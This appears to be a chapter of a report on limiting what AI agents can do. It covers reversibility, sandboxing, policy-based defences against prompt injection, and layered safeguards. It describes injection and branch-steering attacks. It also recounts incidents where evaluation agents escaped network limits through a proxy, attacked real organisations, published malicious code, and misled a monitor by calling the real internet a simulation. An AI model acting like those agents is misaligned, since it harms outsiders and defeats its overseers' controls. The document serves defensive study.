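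Undoing an action takes preparation, because a deleted database can't be rebuilt from the command that deleted it. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes a design in which each tool, before it acts, saves what would be needed to undo the action, such as a copy of the database. Each tool also comes with a script that restores what was saved. No script can undo a payment or an email to an outsider, so the system holds those back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

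*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An agent that leaks an address in a message fails the last condition, even if it deletes the message a second later.

Restoring an earlier state can also do harm. In the experiments, when a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's edits to paragraphs the agent hadn't changed, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

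Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 real tools for reversibility and put 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are not very reliable, because when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI assistant, only 75 matched the original ratings, and most of the others were changed to less reversible. An operator who relies on being able to reverse an action should therefore try reversing it on test data first.

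When an action can't be undone, the system can ask a person before taking it. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and it would have interrupted people about 1.6 times per run. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded through an identifiable action, the rule would have asked about that action every time. Asking before every change, regardless of what the agent had read, would have caught only 18 of these actions. The rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks. Replaying recorded runs can't show how people would have answered.

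### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every change, command or network connection, and they approved about 93% of the requests. The more requests users received, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic now relies more on isolation, which it builds differently for each of three products.

Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a container on the company's servers rather than on the user's machine, and the container's files last only for the session. If the isolation holds, a hijacked agent can still damage those files and misuse any outside services the user has connected. The main danger is that the isolation fails and exposes Anthropic's systems or other customers. This design also means that users have no lasting workspace and that Claude can't work directly on the files on their computers.

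Claude Code has to work on those files, so it runs on the developer's machine inside a sandbox that uses operating system features. Commands can write only inside the project folder and can reach the network only through approved addresses. With these limits in place, Claude Code can run most commands without asking the developer, which reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

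In the remaining worst case, the agent can wreck the project folder. By default, it can also read most of the rest of the computer, and it can send anything it reads out through an approved address. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools and the feature that controls the screen depend on separate permissions.

The design also relies on the user understanding shell commands. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it outside the sandbox, and a tired user may agree. Companies can turn this option off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, much as OpenSSH did before release 10.4. A setting makes Claude Code stop instead.

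Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom couldn't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chooses, and kept the user's credentials outside it. Users can make a folder read-only, read-write or read-write-no-delete. In the last mode, the agent can edit a contract but not delete it. It can presumably still overwrite the contents, so users still need a backup.

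The virtual machine caused problems Anthropic hadn't expected. If it failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic could only offer those companies logs to collect afterwards. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable.

According to Anthropic's current description, shell commands and Claude's own code run inside the virtual machine, while file edits in connected folders and web fetches run directly on the user's computer, under permissions that the application enforces. Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. But the protection of a user's other files now depends partly on Anthropic's own permission software, and Anthropic warns that its custom components have failed while established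 isolation tools have held up across its products.

| Design | Worst case if the isolation holds | Cost | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Loss or misuse of the session's data and connected services | No lasting workspace or direct access to the user's files | Almost nothing |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Loss of the project, and leaks of most readable files through approved addresses | Little delay, but some tools don't work inside it | Judging shell commands |
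| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Loss or leak of the chosen folders, and misuse of connected services | Slow start and poor visibility for security staff | Choosing folders carefully |

Anthropic's rule is to use stronger isolation where users are less able to judge what the agent is about to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly makes whoever controls the product, here Anthropic, responsible for enforcing isolation.

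### An experiment in separating duties

Separation of duties prevents the party that proposes an action from also approving it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) builds and tests a version for agents that run commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, a gate made of ordinary software decides whether to allow it, an executor runs what the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the records later. The gate, its rules and the records are all stored where the agent has no write access.

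The gate accepts both ordinary shell commands and structured requests, which name an operation from a fixed list and give the full path of each file. Structured requests are easier to judge because a shell command can express the same deletion in dozens of ways, such as with an abbreviated file name or a short Python program.

Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run. The gate computes a digest, a short code that changes if any byte changes, of the file it has checked, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. Jing's first version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and then swap in another. In two of seven tests, this deleted a decoy file. Checking the bytes in the executor raised the system's block rate for attacks of this general kind from 61.3% to 90.3%.

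Each approval also works only once. An earlier version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, it blocked every attempt.

Jing measured the whole system on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 workable attempts to disguise a forbidden command. With no protection, 98.3% of the disguised commands got through. A gate that matched text in commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles and checks reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox lowered it to 7.7%. Much of the final improvement therefore came from the sandbox, which is unrelated to separating duties.

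The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran attacks against the real one, and five of the 66 that could test it took effect (7.6%). The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had predicted a different set of five. Of the five that took effect in the real sandbox, three deleted files inside the workspace, and one deleted a decoy on a different drive, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. The result of the fifth was unclear because the agent had created files of its own.

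Because the gate and sandbox follow fixed rules, the 7.7% figure means that nine particular commands out of 117 would get through, probably every time, until somebody closes the gaps. It is not the chance that any given attack will succeed. A designer who plans for the worst action has to assume that an attacker will find one of those nine commands.

The system wrongly refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The refusals happened because the gate allowed work in the computer's temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the working folder. An operator could probably avoid many of them by making the two lists of allowed folders match.

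The protective software had only 1,635 lines and 17 rules, but it contained four serious bugs. Jing found all four by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. One bug made part of the gate refuse every structured request of certain kinds, which made the system look safer than it was.

Jing also tested the simpler alternative of instructing a model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received the same instruction and judged 150 of the cases five times. By the majority of each model's five answers, Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Each model blocked at most one of 30 ordinary tasks, a lower rate than the gate's, although the two samples differed.

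These results make the models look worse than they would with an attentive person in charge. Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming an agent working alone would grant its own request. The same assumption applied to the gate.

The three prompted models also gave inconsistent answers, even though Jing set their temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to zero. Depending on the model, all five answers to the same case agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of the 150 cases. Someone who tested each case only once could therefore have recorded a refusal for a deletion that the model would allow on the next attempt. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer all five times. The gate always gives the same answer when the request and the rules are the same.

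## What if the harmful action and the useful one need the same permission?

An assistant that handles its user's email needs permission to send messages. The same permission lets it send a report to a colleague or the user's tax return to a stranger. An ordinary sandbox helps little here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected prompt can leak data in a plausible-looking message.

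Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the same difficulty with a tool that sends money. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who paid them last week, the agent has to use the tool. If the user asks only for a summary of their inbox, the same call is theft. A fixed rule must either forbid the refund or leave the theft possible. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the point more generally, using an instruction to delete a numbered file as their example. The same words and the same action are routine cleanup if the user wrote the instruction, but destruction of data if a stranger planted it.

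The set A of permitted action sequences is therefore too large if it has to cover every task the agent might receive. The designer needs a smaller set for each task, which can depend on what the user asked for, where each piece of data came from, or both. Source-sink analysis is a design-time search for dangerous routes between data and actions, and the systems below check those routes while the agent is running.

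### Choosing the actions before reading the data

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this rule, so they propose six design patterns that each give up some flexibility.

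The most restrictive design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. The model never sees the result of the action, so text injected into that result can't influence the model.

With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its steps are too general. If a file assistant commits only to finding and moving files, an injection may get it to find confidential ones and move them to a public drive.

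The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools. If an agent is collecting this month's invoices, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then issue a command to send a message to VAR without seeing the address. In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program to carry out these steps. The last pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's message before the model writes its answer, in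 case the message contained an attack.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of code-then-execute. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains why separating the two models isn't enough. An attacker who can't change which tool the agent calls may still change the data that goes into the call. CaMeL therefore adds checks on the data:

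1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
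5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to "send Bob the document he asked for", and Bob made his request in a meeting. The planning model might write a program that opens the shared notes of the last meeting with Bob and uses the quarantined model to extract the name of the document he wanted. The program then fetches the file with that name, looks up Bob's address in the user's contacts and emails him the file.

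Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address and then delete the notes. The program already exists when the interpreter opens the notes, so the line can't add a deletion or a second email. It can't change the recipient either, because the address comes from the contacts.

But it can fool the quarantined model into answering that Bob wanted the payroll file. The interpreter would then fetch that file, whose tag might list only the finance staff as readers. If Bob works in sales, the policy blocks the email. If he works in finance, he receives the wrong attachment, but one he was already allowed to read.

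The attacker has more influence if Bob's address is also in the notes, because the attacker can then substitute a different one. A policy that checks who may read a document would still stop a confidential contract from going to that address, but it would let a public brochure through. The designer could also refuse any address from an untrusted source, but that would block the message when the notes are genuine.

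CaMeL works less well when the data determines the steps. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the full program without reading the list, and anyone who can edit the list could then influence the plan.

The online shop's refund agent has a different problem because its requests come from strangers. To use CaMeL, the shop would have to treat its own standing instruction as the trusted request and the customer's message as untrusted data. The quarantined model could return an order number and a reason from a short list, and a program would do the rest. A customer could still falsely claim that a lamp was cracked, but couldn't use the message to make the agent look up somebody else's address.

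### Information-flow labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses a similar separation but still lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives each piece of data an integrity label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

Labels become stricter when data mixes. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, then a summary of both has the readers

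{Ann, Bob, Cy} ∩ {Bob, Cy, Dee} = {Bob, Cy}.

If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. FIDES can then apply two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and its arguments depend solely on trusted data. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The second policy by itself doesn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it limits who can learn something from the email. A designer can also relax the first policy, for example by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message.

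In an ordinary agent, these policies would quickly block most work. Once the model reads one email from outside, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can't take another consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted fields as named variables and showing the planning model only the names. Trusted fields stay visible, so the model has more information than it would if the system hid everything.

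Sometimes the planning model has to know what a variable contains. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. FIDES can ask a quarantined model whether there is an invitation and limit the answer to yes or no. That answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan, which the operator may decide to accept. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the guests into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but can't use the yes-or-no answer to instruct the planning model to transfer money.

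The labels follow data that the agent copies from one place to another. They don't stop someone from inferring a secret from the order of the agent's actions, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES caught 17 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action indirectly, and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where the data had no influence. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival tracker, NeuroTaint, which caught 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm.

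### Rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) needs only a checking program between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the list for each task and revises it as the agent gathers more information.

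In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and to post. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might fool the model into proposing permission for that too.

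Progent therefore doesn't let the model enlarge the policy by itself. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed replacement, a solver (software that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change to a Progent policy takes effect automatically if the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Otherwise, it needs approval. The operator can leave that decision to a person, or set the software to always refuse or always approve. If it always approves, a prompt injection may be able to widen the policy, but Progent still blocks every call that the current policy doesn't allow. In tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

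Progent's rules limit what form a call can take, but not where its contents come from. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but accepts any text, so the message could include a secret from another email. CaMeL or FIDES could block that message if the recipient wasn't permitted to read the secret.

Sapien, a system from Google, makes the rules depend on earlier steps. Its policy for the refund request requires the agent to list the user's transactions first. The agent may then send money only if both the recipient and the amount appear in last week's payments. Nobody could have written those values into a rule when the user made the request, because they were still in the bank's records. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, Sapien can ask a language model a yes-or-no question, though the answer may be wrong.

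### What the tests found

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure usefulness and security together. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives

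40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and found that they were blocked actions or ones the policy meant to allow.

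The zero is less impressive than it looks because the labels covered every place an attack could appear. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to work out for itself which fields a stranger can write to.

Agents also complete much less work under the policies. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent finished when nobody was attacking.

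| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same policies. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, travel completion rose from 41% to 68%, and newer models would probably do better still. Other tasks failed because the policies block them by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, which blocks the payment. A better model can't recover those tasks, because without the block, anyone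 who could edit the file could also redirect the money.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, again with GPT-4o, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies.

That 1.0% was measured on a model that often resists attacks by itself, so it is weak evidence about the worst permitted action. Tiffany and colleagues came closer to measuring that by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a simple list of allowed tools. Sapien's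 completion rate stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's, but 15–38% of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible.

Two other benchmarks suggest that AgentDojo makes defences look better than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) replaces the fixed attacks with ones that adapt to each defence based only on whether the previous attempt worked. Attacks succeeded more often against many defences that had looked strong, with the largest increases when the user's request left the agent to fill in details from material an attacker could reach. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds 60 open-ended tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful and should be followed. Almost all of the ten defences it tested either were insecure or blocked too much legitimate work.

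### Agents that operate a screen

Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools whose calls have a clear meaning. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes, and the planning model can't view the screen without being exposed to whatever text is on it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model anticipate what might appear on screen. The planning model's program observes the screen through a quarantined model, checks a prediction such as whether a cookie notice is showing, and follows one of several prepared branches. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's programs averaged about five tool calls and four branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, they averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and a typical run left about half of the program unused.

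The test used 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With protection, it completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The higher figure applies only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. The protection used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent when the planning model wrote one program in advance, as in CaMeL, but almost 30 times as many when it chose each step in turn, as in FIDES.

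Planning ahead also leaves open an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The program may include a branch for dismissing cookie notices, because so many websites have them. If an advertiser draws a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicks it and lands on the advertiser's site. The advertiser doesn't have to add an instruction, because clicking on cookie notices is already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for its opinion, but some versions of the attack got past both.

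Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, respond by limiting what each branch can do. Before the agent sees the screen, their system, COBRA, sets which sites, operations and values each branch may use. It then checks the messages the computer sends to websites, rather than the clicks. Of 74 attacks from a benchmark they built, 87.8% succeeded against the adapted CaMeL, which ran without CaMeL's data policies, and 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent. On the full benchmark, no attack succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the completion rate on harmless tasks. On four benchmarks by other researchers, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

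COBRA's limits are only as precise as its description of each website. Without an approved list of a site's operations, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. It also doesn't count repeated operations, so the shop would still need its daily refund ceiling.

### What the guarantees cover

The strongest of these guarantees is that untrusted text can't make the agent take an action outside the plan or policy, even if the text completely fools the model that reads it. With reader labels, the agent also can't copy data to someone who isn't entitled to it. Both guarantees hold only if the interpreter or checking program works, every action passes through it, the labels are correct and the tools work as described.

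The guarantee does not cover false content in a permitted answer. If the user asks for a summary of three emails, an attacker who wrote one of them can instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary or to report that a late project is on schedule. The user may then make a bad decision even though the agent took no forbidden action. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that steer an agent towards one of several legitimate products. An attacker can also make the agent stop working, because the rules do not forbid inaction.

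The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests from the user either. Sapien doesn't check whether the user should be asking for something, so it would help draft a fraudulent email, or delete the wrong file if the user named it. A request can also be harmful without the user knowing. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted the attacker's prompt into Claude Code themselves. Systems that trust the user's words would have treated stealing the credentials as part of the task.

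Finally, the software will enforce a wrong policy as faithfully as a right one, which makes it important to know who wrote it.

### Who writes the policy?

When a person asks an agent to "sort out the emails from my landlord", they probably don't know which tools the agent has or what arguments those tools accept. The agent's developer knows this but hasn't seen the request. A language model can read both the request and the tool descriptions, so it is the obvious candidate to write the policy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how people specify such policies and found four research papers in which a model writes the policy and a person reviews it, but none of the products surveyed did this.

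Tiffany and colleagues defend letting one model restrict another. Their policy writer sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't reach it. It also does one short, well-defined job, whereas the agent may stray from its task over dozens of steps. This is a good defense against prompt injection, but the policy writer can still misunderstand the request. If the request is vague, Sapien writes a broad policy that may permit harmful calls.

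Letting a model write the policy therefore weakens the guarantee. If an engineer has written and tested a rule, the shop can promise that a certain refund will never go through. It can't promise this when a model has just written the rule, only that the software will enforce whatever the model wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests an ideal test, in which the policy must match the request on every action the agent could take. Nobody can run this test directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has one model draft a policy and another criticise it, then verifies the result formally. On a medical benchmark, the policies covered considerably more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded ones. Even so, formal verification can't show that the user wanted the properties it proves.

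The policy writer may also be less isolated than its designers think. When a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a model-written summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all of which were added to the conversation as user messages. A system that bases its policy on the user's latest message would therefore read the summary instead.

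In one example, a user asks a banking agent what they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. The summary later lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy allows it. The attack can also work without an instruction. In another test, the user had named the account for their rent, and a planted notice gave a different account as plain information. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the planted account in 91% of cases with one policy writer and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

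Progent normally writes its policy once per session, which would have avoided this. But agents limited to the first policy completed 12% of the user's later tasks, compared with 68% when Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request. They propose keeping an authenticated copy of everything the user typed and giving the policy writer only that copy. Under their proposal, the agent still works from the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs with this change.

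The change doesn't help if the user never names the account and simply asks the agent to pay the attached invoice. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges by text alone. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a payment from a legitimate invoice and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If a forger copies the landlord's usual invoice and changes only the account number, in a way that leaves nothing to tell the two apart, the distance is 0, and the system will pay the forger as often as the landlord. To do better, it needs information from outside the text, such as proof of who sent the invoice.

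An operator can still limit the damage from a badly written policy. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task and that no model-written policy can override. A bank could use one to forbid payments above $1,000 to an account the customer has never paid before. The agent might still pay one month's rent to a forger, but it couldn't send the forger the customer's savings in a single payment.

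## What happens when a limit fails, and how much do further layers add?

Engineers usually work out the worst permitted action from the limits they think they have set. If one of those limits is missing or broken, the agent can do more than they planned for. This happened in the summer of 2026 to three organisations that test AI models, and all three published accounts.

### Intended limits and real ones

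The tests measured how well models could attack computer systems, mostly by having an agent break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, which also let them contact strangers and post on public websites. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of that model's 43 runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to push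 for the code's approval. The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had no fine-grained control over what the agents did online, although it used such controls in all its other evaluations. It also had no dedicated real-time monitor for the runs. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. No agent escaped the virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but none tried to.

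Anthropic's agents were supposed to reach only simulated machines. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, had left them with internet access. In one incident, agents in four runs attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real records. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident involving the same partner and kind of misconfiguration.

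The network block was missing, and nobody had checked that it was there. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests ran. Its first search found six affected runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. An engineer could have found the fault much faster by trying to open a website from the test machine.

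OpenAI blocked its agents' network access except through an internal proxy, which was meant only for installing software packages (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the agents were also supposed to work separately. But they could use the proxy to leave one another messages and, because of flaws the proxy's maker didn't know about, to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent tried to reach the internet directly, was blocked by the outbound controls, and got out through the proxy instead.

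OpenAI also had warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these observations were. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents accessed the internet again the next day.

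These agents had been told to attack things, and their usual filters were off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do harm. They are better evidence about how reliable limits are, because each organisation employs security specialists and knew it was testing dangerous abilities, yet was wrong about what its agents could reach. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

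### Which parts break

Some limits are more likely to fail than others. The established isolation software Anthropic uses has held up, while a network filter the company wrote itself let Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. According to Anthropic, skilled attackers had tested the established tools for years before AI agents existed, so other people had already found and fixed many of the flaws.

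How much hostile testing a component has withstood in its current role matters more than whether it was bought or written in-house. OpenAI's proxy was a commercial product called Artifactory, whose main job is to store and deliver software packages, but OpenAI was also relying on it to keep capable agents off the internet.

### Planning for one failure

A designer can repeat the worst-case calculation with each limit removed in turn. The online shop allows refunds of up to $50 each and $2,000 a day. If the $50 limit fails, the daily ceiling still limits the loss to $2,000. If the daily ceiling fails, the agent can pay out $480,000 in an unattended night. The shop had decided it could tolerate a loss of $5,000, so its design is adequate if the $50 limit fails but not if the daily ceiling does.

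The shop could pay refunds from a separate account and keep only $5,000 in it. Then either limit could fail and the shop would still stay within its tolerable loss. Nuclear engineers call the requirement to withstand any one failure the single-failure criterion. The account helps only if it really is separate. If a program tops it up whenever the balance runs low, the shop loses the protection.

This method suits limits that quantify the possible damage. Many other safeguards, such as a person who approves requests or a model that screens them, catch only some harmful actions. For these, the designer needs to know how often all the layers will miss the same action.

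### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and any one of them can block an action alone. If their misses are independent, all three miss together at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. Layers often aren't independent, because an action that looks harmless to one reviewer tends to look harmless to another.

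Reliability engineers have a simple correction called the beta-factor model, which dates from work on nuclear plants in the 1970s. Let q be each layer's miss rate and β the fraction of those misses that come from a shared cause, which defeats every layer at once. The shared cause then occurs at a rate of βq. Each layer also fails separately at a rate of (1 − β)q. With n layers, the joint miss rate is approximately

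βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, and a tenth of those misses have a cause shared by all three, the chance that an attempt gets past every layer is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%. About 11 of every 1,000 harmful attempts then succeed, compared with one if the layers failed independently.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
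|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The second layer helps a lot even when the layers share a cause of failure, but the fourth adds almost nothing, because no number of layers can bring the rate below βq, here 1%. Halving β to 0.05 with three layers would lower the rate to 0.59%. So a designer with three layers should usually look for what those layers have in common before adding another.

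The model is crude because it gives every layer the same miss rate and assumes that a shared cause defeats all of them, when it might defeat only two. β is also hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from long records of breakdowns, but agent safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have such records. Attackers also search deliberately for a shared cause, so a β measured on accidental errors may be far too low for attacks.

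### Where the shared causes are

The most obvious further layer is a model that judges another model of the same kind. For its September assessment, Anthropic replayed the recorded incidents through one of its monitors, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads what an agent has done and flags reckless behaviour. In the incident with the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

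Seeing a model's reasoning can also help a monitor catch harm. In another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model largely because the model had written that it was causing harm. Its actions alone didn't trigger the monitor. An operator could run two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, since each catches cases the other misses.

Using a different company's model as the monitor might also lower β, but perhaps not by much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and warn that invalid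 justifications could make monitoring harder.

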